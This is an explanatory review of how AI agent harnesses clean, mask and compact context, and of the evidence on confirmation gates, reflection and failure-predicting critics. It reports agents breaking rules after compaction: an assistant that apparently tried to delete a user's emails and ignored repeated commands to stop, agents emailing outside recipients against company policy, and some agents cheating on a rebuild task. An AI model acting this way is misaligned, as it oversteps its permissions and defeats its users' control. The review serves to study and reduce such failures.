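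Researchers disagree about why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame misunderstandings about what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search for documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-message accuracy. With some search methods, consolidating the conversation closed the gap completely, which is encouraging for context cleaning. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used training to bring small models to 92–100% of their single-message performance, but a developer who rents a model usually can't retrain it this way.

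### Retrieving the most similar blocks

SABER's confirmation questions make the history longer, and Cuadron and colleagues worry that old confirmations will mislead the model. Their auxiliary model therefore divides the history into blocks and writes a short summary of each. The harness stores every summary with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. When the user sends a message q, the harness keeps the N blocks with the highest values of

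$$\mathrm{sim}\bigl(e_k,\,e(q)\bigr)$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding of block k and $e(q)$ is the embedding of the message.

In Cuadron and colleagues' ablation, N was at most 16. Runs were limited to 30 turns, so the cleaning may have removed little unless the blocks were very short. They also left the cleaning on in every configuration, so its separate effect is unknown.

The weakness of this method is that a rule can matter to a request without resembling it. Suppose an airline customer writes "Please add two checked bags to my Denver trip", and the harness keeps two blocks. The similarity scores here are invented:

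| Block | Summary | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer is saving her Visa for a hotel and doesn't want it charged | 0.18 |
| 2 | Agent found the Denver reservation, originally paid by Visa | 0.71 |
| 3 | Customer asked about bags; agent quoted the fee | 0.83 |
| 4 | Agent moved the return flight to Sunday | 0.49 |

The harness keeps blocks 2 and 3. The model sees a reservation paid by Visa and charges the bags to the same card. The tool accepts the charge, so the mistake produces no error. A confirmation question that named the card might help, but a reminder of the airline's policy wouldn't, because the policy allows the charge.

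Confirmations also make the search harder. After SABER asks about an action, the user's latest message may simply be "yes". That word gives the harness almost no information about which blocks matter, and a search for it may well return earlier confirmations.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ACON*, tested a similar method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks across simulated apps for payments, music and notes. GPT-4.1 was the agent, and the results for 168 tasks were:

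| What the agent read | Success rate | Largest input (tokens) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 56.0% | 9,930 | 16.1 |
| Most recent steps | 45.8% | 6,730 | 28.5 |
| Most similar steps | 27.4% | 8,390 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary summary | 43.5% | 6,930 | 24.0 |
| ACON's summary | 56.5% | 7,330 | 22.8 |

Retrieval by similarity halved the success rate and doubled the number of steps, probably because the agent had to repeat work it could no longer see. This result doesn't test SABER directly, because SABER retrieves summarized blocks and uses new customer messages as search queries. But retrieval did worse than keeping the latest steps, so it isn't always harmless.

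### Masking and summarizing

Tool results take up most of a coding agent's input. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found in preliminary tests that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. *Observation masking* replaces old results with a short placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The model can still see that it opened a file, and it can reopen the file if it needs the contents.

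Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summarizing on SWE-bench Verified. Masking removed results older than ten turns. Summarizing condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost per task.

| Agent model | Full history | Masking | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
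| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods cut costs by roughly half in four of the five set-ups. Neither raised the solve rate by a statistically significant amount, and both lowered it for Gemini with thinking on. These results support cleaning the context to save money, but not to prevent mistakes.

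Summarizing also made runs longer. With thinking turned off, Gemini took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. On 50 tasks, a combined method, which masked first and summarized only long runs, cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

The right settings depend on the harness. The ten-turn window worked in SWE-agent but performed badly in OpenHands, where masking needed a 58-turn window to match summarizing. Coding also suits masking because tool results are long and files are easy to reopen. A booking agent could look up a reservation again, but only if it detects that it needs to.

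Anthropic's API can delete old tool results from an agent's context. The company reported that this alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Search agents may benefit more than other agents because they collect many useless pages. When Salle and colleagues added a similar deletion step to ordinary summarizing, they found no measurable improvement on long research and programming tasks.

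ACON is designed to improve the summary itself. Kang and colleagues ran practice tasks with and without compression and picked those where the agent succeeded with the full history but failed with the summary. A language model compared the two histories, identified what the summary lacked and revised the instructions for writing summaries. A second round made the summaries shorter. The resulting average success rate of 56.5% matched the rate with the full history, but success on the hardest tasks fell from 39.7% to 30.2%.

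In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the method did much worse with newer models. They ran each AppWorld task twice and compressed the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens.

| What the agent read | MiniMax-M3: success | pass^2 | Kimi-K2.7-Code: success | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
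| Most recent steps | 63.7% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 47.0% |
| Summary with OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Summary with ACON's prompt | 62.2% | 47.0% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
| Summary with Min and colleagues' prompt | 77.1% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% |

To find out what goes wrong, Min and colleagues restored the same saved state many times and let the agent continue with either the original history or the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed about 11 percentage points more often. The agent also repeated more calls. They used this difference to rank summaries, then had a model rewrite the prompt based on the better and worse examples. Their score counts only errors and repeated calls, so it would miss a summary that leads the agent to charge the wrong card.

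Most coding agents use a limit far higher than 4,096 tokens. Salle and colleagues let histories grow to between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens before *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the history with a summary. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well across that range. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on a test of reproducing research papers when compaction happened late, and 0.38 when it happened early and often.

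Salle and colleagues also compared five compaction methods, and none beat having the agent's own model write the summary. Having the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 write it instead left Opus's score on the research-paper test about the same but reduced GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. Saving the full history in a file that the agent could reopen didn't help. The test used only three papers, with two runs for each configuration, so small differences mean little. Still, a compaction method that works for one model may lower another's score substantially.

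### Rules missing from the summary

These scores can stay high even when the summary leaves out a rule. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. The agent could recover its progress from its files after compaction, but the rules appeared only in the conversation. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely comes back. On average, the first summary lacked about one of the three rules, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65.

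The instructions for writing the summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but models still left some out. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A summary written to help the agent continue tends to preserve the goal better than the limits. Losing a limit is more dangerous than losing a feature request, since a missing feature can be added later. An agent that loses the instruction "don't touch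 the production database" may do permanent damage.

Chen measured whether agents then break the missing rules. In one task, a company rule forbids email to outside recipients. After some routine work and a compaction, a user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Across nine such tasks and seven models, agents never broke the rule when they had the full history. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs overall, with a rate of 0% when the summary still contained the rule and 38% when it didn't.

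Swapping the summarizer showed that the problem arose in the summaries. As the agent, GLM-5.1 broke a rule in 7% of runs after its own summaries and in 53% after DeepSeek's. When Chen wrote a summary without the rule, GLM broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring it to the summary reduced this to zero.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which make violations more likely. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing private data, which models tend to follow without being told.

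Whether a rule survives compaction also depends on where it appears. In Chen's tests, rules survived in the system message, which many harnesses don't compact, but the same rules could be lost when they came from the user, a memory file or a tool result. In τ-bench, the airline's policy would therefore normally be safe, but a customer's request not to use her Visa could be lost.

### The OpenClaw inbox

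In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she reported that it tried to delete emails anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop. In her explanation, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, she said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

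Her account is the main evidence for the cause, but it leaves some questions open. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed some. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she wrote "Stop don't do anything". Reports also differ on the damage. Fortune (2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the incident database describes only an attempt.

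An experiment inspired by the case makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a gpt-oss-120b agent a simulated inbox and nearly the same instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. These included 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lacked the instruction (37%) and two of the 25 where the summary included it (8%).

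When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one example, the summary wrongly described the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting which ones to delete. If such errors were common, the restated instruction often conflicted with a false description of the task.

### A protected store for rules and facts

A harness can protect rules by keeping them out of the material it summarizes. Chen's harness saves each rule word for word and adds it back after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens. In the tests of ordinary compaction, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models. In a test with three models, agents completed 99% of permitted actions with the saved rule and 90% with the full history, so the saved rule didn't make them overcautious.

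Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify the rules. It reads each user message and copies any standing instruction into a separate list. The summarizers they tested kept only 17% of such instructions on average, while the list captured between 90.3% and 95.1%, depending on the type of conversation. When they added the list to the summary, the share of follow-up questions on which the model followed the instruction rose from about 54% to at least 93%. Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

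Simpler measures helped less. A summarizing prompt designed to preserve instructions kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats. Marking instructions as important raised the share kept from 24.4% to 38.3% with one summarizer. Users can also repeat an instruction, though the benefit levels off.

A list that only grows causes a problem when users change their minds. If it contains both "don't delete anything until I confirm" and a later "go ahead and delete the newsletters", the model has to infer that the permission covers only newsletters. A harness could give each entry a scope and mark those the user has withdrawn, but a mistake in either could remove a rule that still applies.

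Confirmed facts, such as a reservation's fare class, need more care than rules because they can become outdated without anyone in the conversation mentioning it. Even if the agent has stored them, it still needs to read the record again before a write.

Even a perfect store only ensures that the model sees the rule, not that it follows it, as the 13 sessions with a restated instruction show. A gate that requires a recorded approval for every deletion would have stopped all of them, whatever the summary contained. A judge that reads the same summary as the agent offers less protection.

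## Results of combining confirmation, reflection and context cleaning

SABER adds confirmation, reflection and context cleaning to the same agent, so its results are the main evidence on how well the three work together. Cuadron and colleagues report large gains, but these depend heavily on the model and on errors in the benchmark.

### The experiment

The three main models were Qwen3-Thinking, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Claude served as their own auxiliary models. In the main results, Qwen3-Thinking's auxiliary model was Qwen3-Instruct, which is the same size but tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4 also simulated the customer. Every run stopped after 30 turns, and each τ-bench score is an average of three runs. Each baseline used the same main model in the benchmark's standard set-up.

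Cuadron and colleagues ran the airline and retail tasks in their original form and in a corrected version they call τ-Bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, they tested only Qwen to limit costs and could apply only reflection, so that result doesn't measure the combined effect of the three safeguards.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
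| Retail, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% → 45.1% | – | – |

SABER raised the score in ten of the twelve τ-bench comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-5, which lost 0.6 points on the original retail tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4, which lost 1.3 points on the corrected ones. The scores are average success rates. Cuadron and colleagues ran every task three times but did not report pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

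The paper's text doesn't always match this table. It reports a 3.1-point gain for GPT-5 on Retail, but that figure is GPT-5's gain on the corrected airline tasks. It gives the SWE-bench gain as "about 4" points in one place and 7% in others, while the table shows 2.5 points, a relative gain of 6%. It also describes gains as "consistently larger" on the corrected tasks, although two of the six were smaller.

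The SWE-bench gain could easily be due to chance, because a single score near 44% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 30-turn limit probably cut many runs short, since Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 44 to 52 turns in Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests of shortened histories. Leading agents solved about 77% to 79% of these tasks in the second half of 2025. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that stricter tests lowered four of those scores by 12 to 17 points, so some wrong repairs pass the benchmark's original tests.

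### Wrong answers in the benchmark

In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest available version. The original reference answer exchanged item 8069050545 for itself, although the shop's policy requires a different option. An agent that correctly chose the cheapest version, item 3609437808, failed because its final database differed from the reference. The corrected reference answer includes the exchange for item 3609437808.

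The task in which the passenger wanted to move four flights and charge a particular card had a similar error. Its original reference contained no change to the booking, so an agent that did what the passenger asked would fail.

Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. They estimate that errors had capped scores at about 70% on Airline and 92% on Retail. These ceilings imply that about 15 airline tasks and nine retail tasks were impossible to pass, fewer than were corrected. Some corrections only remove a needless calculation or allow the same changes in another order, which shouldn't affect a score based on the final database. The corrected version also adds detail to the simulated customer's vague instructions.

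A second team found about as many faulty airline tasks before learning of this audit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identified 25: nine with answers that contradicted the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is 10.4 of 50 tasks before and 10.0 of 25 after, so the agents had reliably solved almost none of the excluded tasks. This is partly because the team started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, but they also checked each task by hand.

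The audit by Kirgis and colleagues supports Cuadron and colleagues' judgment that many tasks were faulty. It provides less evidence on whether the new answers are right, because Kirgis and colleagues removed the tasks instead of repairing them. At least one repair is debatable. In that task, a passenger says the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference answer left the reservation alone, while the corrected one looks it up and cancels it without confirming the approval. An agent that refuses to take the passenger's word for it would now fail.

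Low scores on the original airline tasks are also hard to interpret because an agent can often pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on Airline and 6% on Retail. GPT-5's unguarded Airline score of 45.3% was only about seven points higher than that baseline.

### What correction did to the gains

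Correcting the airline tasks helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than the safeguard did. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Correction alone | SABER's gain, original tasks | SABER's gain, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +33.6 | +17.3 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +20.8 | +4.7 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | +9.2 | +14.0 | +19.7 |

GPT-5's unguarded score went from the lowest of the three models to the highest. Benchmark repairs don't always change rankings this much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents nearly unchanged.

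If the 70% ceiling is right, formerly impossible tasks can account for at most 30 of GPT-5's 33.6 points. The rest must come from the clearer customer instructions or from chance. Those instructions may also explain why the safeguard helped GPT-5 so little on the corrected tasks. On an original task with two credit cards, a confirmation question could prompt the customer to specify the right one. If the corrected instructions already lead the customer to name the card, the question is less useful. Qwen presumably made more mistakes of other kinds that clearer instructions didn't prevent.

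GPT-5 may also have had little room left to improve. With SABER, all three models scored between 78.2% and 82.0% on the corrected airline tasks, although their scores without it differed by more than 20 points. OpenRouter uses the same corrected tasks with a different user simulator, and its best score in November 2026 was only 80.0%. Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors. For example, one task checks the agent's messages for the text "23553", so an agent that correctly reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails.

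### Sampling error

Three runs per task reduce the luck of individual runs, but they don't make up for having only 50 tasks. If s is the standard deviation of the gain from one task to another, the average gain over n tasks has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Cuadron and colleagues don't report s, the standard deviation across tasks, or confidence intervals. Reddy and colleagues' interval for their airline gates, roughly 4 to 21 points on 50 tasks, implies an s of about 0.31 with five runs per task. With three runs, s would be somewhat larger, perhaps 0.35. An s of 0.35 would give a standard error of 5 points on Airline and 3.3 on Retail, or 95% margins of about 10 and 6 points.

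By this rough standard, five of the twelve gains are larger than chance would easily produce. These are all four of Qwen's gains and GPT-5's gain on the original airline tasks. None of Claude Sonnet 4's gains is that large. On the corrected tasks, only Qwen clearly benefited. The two losses are also well within the margin, so they don't show that SABER harmed those models. Smaller benefits for GPT-5 and Claude remain plausible, but confirming them would take more tasks.

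### What each mechanism contributed

Cuadron and colleagues also tested reflection and confirmation separately, with Qwen as the main model and the corrected tasks:

| Domain | No safeguard | Reflection | Confirmation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

On Airline, reflection added 10.0 points, confirmation 10.7, and the two together 20.7. Cuadron and colleagues call this "synergy", but the combined gain is exactly the sum of the separate ones. At face value, this suggests that the two mechanisms fixed different mistakes.

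On Retail, each mechanism alone did about three points better than both together. The paper suggests that the benchmark may be saturated. Saturation could explain why a second mechanism didn't help, but not why the score fell, and the other two models scored above 81% on these tasks without any safeguard. The fall may be chance, given a margin of about 6 points, or confirmations and reminders together may have made more conversations reach the 30-turn limit. The retail results give no reason to use both.

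The airline figures differ slightly from those in the main results, where Qwen rose from 58.5% to 78.2%. One task missing from Qwen's main results would explain the difference. The ablation's 58.0% and 78.7% correspond to 87 and 118 successes in 150 runs, or three runs of each of 50 tasks. The main table's 58.5% and 78.2% match 86 and 115 successes in 147 runs, or three runs of each of 49 tasks. GPT-5's unguarded 78.9% also fits 147 runs, but its 82.0% with SABER fits 150 and not 147, so its 3.1-point gain may compare slightly different sets of tasks.

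Cuadron and colleagues announced a test without context cleaning but did not report one. According to the ablation's caption, cleaning was on "in all settings". If that includes the baseline, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of cleaning. But the retail baseline is 66.9%, the same as in the main results, where the unguarded agent used the ordinary set-up. The baseline may therefore have had no cleaning, in which case each column's gain includes the effect of cleaning.

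Suppose that is so, and that cleaning, reflection and confirmation add c, r and v points independently. Then

$$c=(c+r)+(c+v)-(c+r+v)$$

On Airline this gives 10.0 + 10.7 − 20.7 = 0, so cleaning contributed nothing. On Retail it gives 13.9 + 13.6 − 10.8 = 16.7, so cleaning produced the whole gain, while reflection and confirmation each lowered the score by about three points. Because the same assumptions lead to opposite conclusions, this ablation alone is not a good basis for crediting or dismissing any part of SABER.

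Evidence from a related benchmark makes it less likely that context cleaning has a large effect. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examined failures on τ²-bench and attributed only one, in which the agent got stuck in a loop, to a polluted context. It concluded that a method aimed at this problem may have little room to improve scores there.

### The choice of auxiliary model

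Qwen's large gain also depended on its auxiliary model. SABER added 19.7 points on the corrected airline tasks when Qwen3-Instruct was the auxiliary, but only about 10 when Qwen3-Thinking filled both roles. Changing the auxiliary therefore mattered about as much as adding reflection or confirmation. Cuadron and colleagues don't explain the difference and leave the best pairings to future work.

This makes the comparison between models uneven. The main table shows the better of Qwen's two pairings, while GPT-5 and Claude had only themselves as auxiliaries and might have gained more with another model. Qwen's gain is also likely to be somewhat smaller on new tasks, because picking the better of two results tends to favor the one helped by chance.

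Using the same model as agent and judge isn't always a disadvantage. When *Think Before You Act* compared judges in its airline tests, a GPT-4.1 agent scored slightly lower with itself as judge (67.3%) than with any other model (68.0% to 72.0%). But a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent scored 65.3% with itself as judge, which was within its range with other judges (64.7% to 68.0%).

The choice of auxiliary may matter more in SABER because the main model works with text the auxiliary writes, not just its yes/no answers.

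### Replications and later use

No independent test of the full safeguard appears to have been published by early December 2026. Cuadron and colleagues presented the SABER paper as a poster at an ICLR 2026 workshop on memory for agents and released their code. They describe the added delay as marginal but give no measurements of delay or cost. Other teams have tested related gates, such as PolicyGuard and JevAct, but these gates rely on a judge instead of asking the customer about each write, so their results don't confirm SABER's figures.

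The benchmark corrections have had more influence. Sierra credits the SABER analysis as the basis for more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only the 26 airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no error. Across 15 models, accuracy was clearly higher on these tasks than on the full set of 50. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve, so faulty answers don't explain why agents are erratic. The models' confidence matched their results better, as expected, since a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. The highest accuracy on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for these 26 tasks is 83.1%.

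Oliva (2026) explains in *Auto Exacto* that OpenRouter's scores on the corrected airline tasks help decide which provider receives a customer's request, but warns that they are not equivalent to the airline scores usually published. Other leaderboards can obscure this difference. Steel.dev, for example, lists OpenRouter's 79.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 below the 88.2% that StepFun reported for its own model, with a general warning that set-ups differ. The correction moved GPT-5's score by 33.6 points, so a nine-point gap between scores from different versions of the test is weak evidence of which agent is better.

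## When intervening makes an agent worse

A safeguard can rescue some runs and spoil others, and an average score shows only the net effect. SABER's two small losses may have been chance, but Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger loss in *The Intervention Paradox*. When they added a second model that predicted failure well, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points.

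### Recovery and disruption

Suppose a developer runs the same tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with a safeguard. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The *recovery rate* r is the share of those failures that the safeguard turns into successes. The *disruption rate* d is the share of the agent's successes that the safeguard turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

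$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks from a simulated household, where their agent failed 89% of the time. They estimated r at 0.12 and d at 0.56, which puts the threshold at 0.56/0.68, or 0.82. The agent's failure rate exceeds that threshold, so the expected gain is positive, at 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The safeguard spoiled more than half of the agent's successes, but this did little harm overall because the agent succeeded on only 11% of tasks.

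If an agent fails 10% of the time, a safeguard raises its overall success rate only when 0.1r > 0.9d, where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it spoils. This means d must be less than one ninth of r. For example, a safeguard that rescues 45% of the agent's failures lowers the overall success rate if it spoils more than 5% of its successes.

The same safeguard can therefore help a weak agent and hurt a strong one. For example, a gate with r = 0.30 and d = 0.05 raises the success rate by 9 points for an agent that fails 40% of the time and lowers it by 1.5 points for one that fails 10% of the time.

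### An accurate critic that lowered scores

The second model in the experiment was a *critic*, a small model that Vasudev and colleagues trained to estimate, during a run, whether the agent would eventually fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means it gave a randomly chosen failed case a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one about 94% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

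When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the harness intervened in one of two ways. *Rollback* undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. *Append* kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The harness could intervene up to three times per task. The experiment tested each method with both the critic's raw probabilities and probabilities corrected for overconfidence, for a total of four variants.

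The three benchmarks were HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; GAIA, which has mixed assistant tasks such as web research; and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. The table shows each agent's success rate when it works alone and the range across the four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA: alone | With critic | GAIA: alone | With critic | ALFWorld: alone | With critic |
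|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. Rollback lowered MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA score by about 26 points. By the paper's estimate, it would have raised the score by 4 points if applied only to runs that were going to fail. The interventions must therefore have caused failures on about 30 of every 100 tasks, nearly half of those MiniMax could solve alone. This is consistent with the paper's ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax, but not with its table of pooled counts, which lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions.

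The gains on ALFWorld were small. The largest was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014. That was the best result from four variants, and if the p-value is uncorrected, adjusting for four comparisons raises it to about 0.056. The evidence for the losses on HotPotQA is much stronger.

### Thresholds, timing and feedback

A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the harm. Vasudev and colleagues varied the critic's threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, and success ranged from 43% to 54%, compared with 57% without a critic. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than one with 0.6 billion.

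When random interventions replaced the critic at the same rate, Qwen succeeded 49.0% of the time, compared with 51.0% with the critic. That two-point difference means little, since the critic's set-up had scored 54.7% in the main experiment. Most of the harm apparently came from the interruptions themselves.

Replacing the standard warning with a longer explanation written by the agent's own model had opposite effects on two agents. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without intervention, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

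### Interrupting a run that is going well

Every HotPotQA run that the interventions spoiled was one the agent alone would have solved within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man". Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead, and the benchmark marked it wrong. In other runs, the agent abandoned a correct answer, started searching and ran out of steps. MiniMax gave no answer in 3.3% of its HotPotQA runs without the critic and in 46.1% with it.

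Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. Because of their result, *AEGIS* (2026), a safeguard for robots, includes a check for early harm. But even when the harness intervened only after the fifth step, Qwen scored 53.0% on HotPotQA, four points below its score without the harness. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the gain, with 4.3% for rollback and 5.8% for the warning.

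Comparing separate runs also exaggerates both rates, because an agent's result on the same task can change by chance, and some of these changes are counted as recoveries or disruptions. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, comparing two sets of runs without any safeguard would give 0.5 for both r and d. The difference between gains and losses is still right on average.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by copying a run at a chosen moment and continuing it both with and without an intervention. The agent, Qwen3-14B, always chose the most likely next word, so the intervention was the only difference between the copies. Without intervention, it solved 93 of 106 ALFWorld tasks, far more than the agents in the earlier study.

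The intervention only made the agent look around the room again. In ordinary runs, it turned 2 of the 13 failures into successes (r = 0.15) and 6 of the 93 successes into failures (d = 0.065). At those rates, the intervention helps only if the agent fails more than about 30% of the time, and this agent failed 12% of the time. The success rate fell by 3.8 points, although a loss this small could be due to chance.

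Xiao and colleagues gave the agent an outdated description of the room, then had it look again. The second look rescued 17 runs but caused 10 others to fail. In another set of 67 tasks, they compared looking again with asking the agent to replan without new information. In runs where nothing was wrong, replanning lowered success by 14.9 points and looking again lowered it by 9.0. Asking an agent to reconsider without new information may therefore be riskier than having it look again.

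They then trained a program to predict the agent's chance of success with and without another look, and to intervene only when the look seemed worthwhile. Across 300 runs, three quarters of which had a planted error, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%. The program turned 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures, and it never intervened in a run without a planted error. A simpler detector of faulty observations, set to intervene about as often, raised success by 2.0 percentage points, so predicting the benefit may have added little.

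### What a high AUROC can hide

A critic can predict failure well across tasks without being able to tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. A predictor that knows only these failure rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but it gives every run of a task the same score, so it can't identify which run to interrupt.

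In their larger datasets, predictors based on the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task by the same agent. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on steps pooled from 21 tasks, so its score of 0.94 may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. If so, the result is less paradoxical, because the critic was never accurate at what the harness used it for.

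The failures that are easiest to predict may also be the hardest to fix. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, solving 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine tenths of its failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. An alarm based on task difficulty would flag these failures and miss those on easy tasks, which a retry would usually fix. Assunção also worked on the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

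Better prediction can still improve results in some settings. *ACRO* (2026) compared critics for simulated robots on three tasks, and the critic with the highest AUROC (0.939) also gave the highest success rate, 77.6% compared with 71.3% for the default critic.

### Why gates on writes are different

These results don't refute the case for gating state-changing actions. The critic could fire at any step, and in one set of Qwen's HotPotQA runs it intervened at least three times on 78 of 100 tasks. By contrast, JevAct's full write gate flagged fewer than four calls per ten airline tasks. HotPotQA tasks also involve only answering questions, with no bookings or deletions to check, so an interruption can only help by improving the answer.

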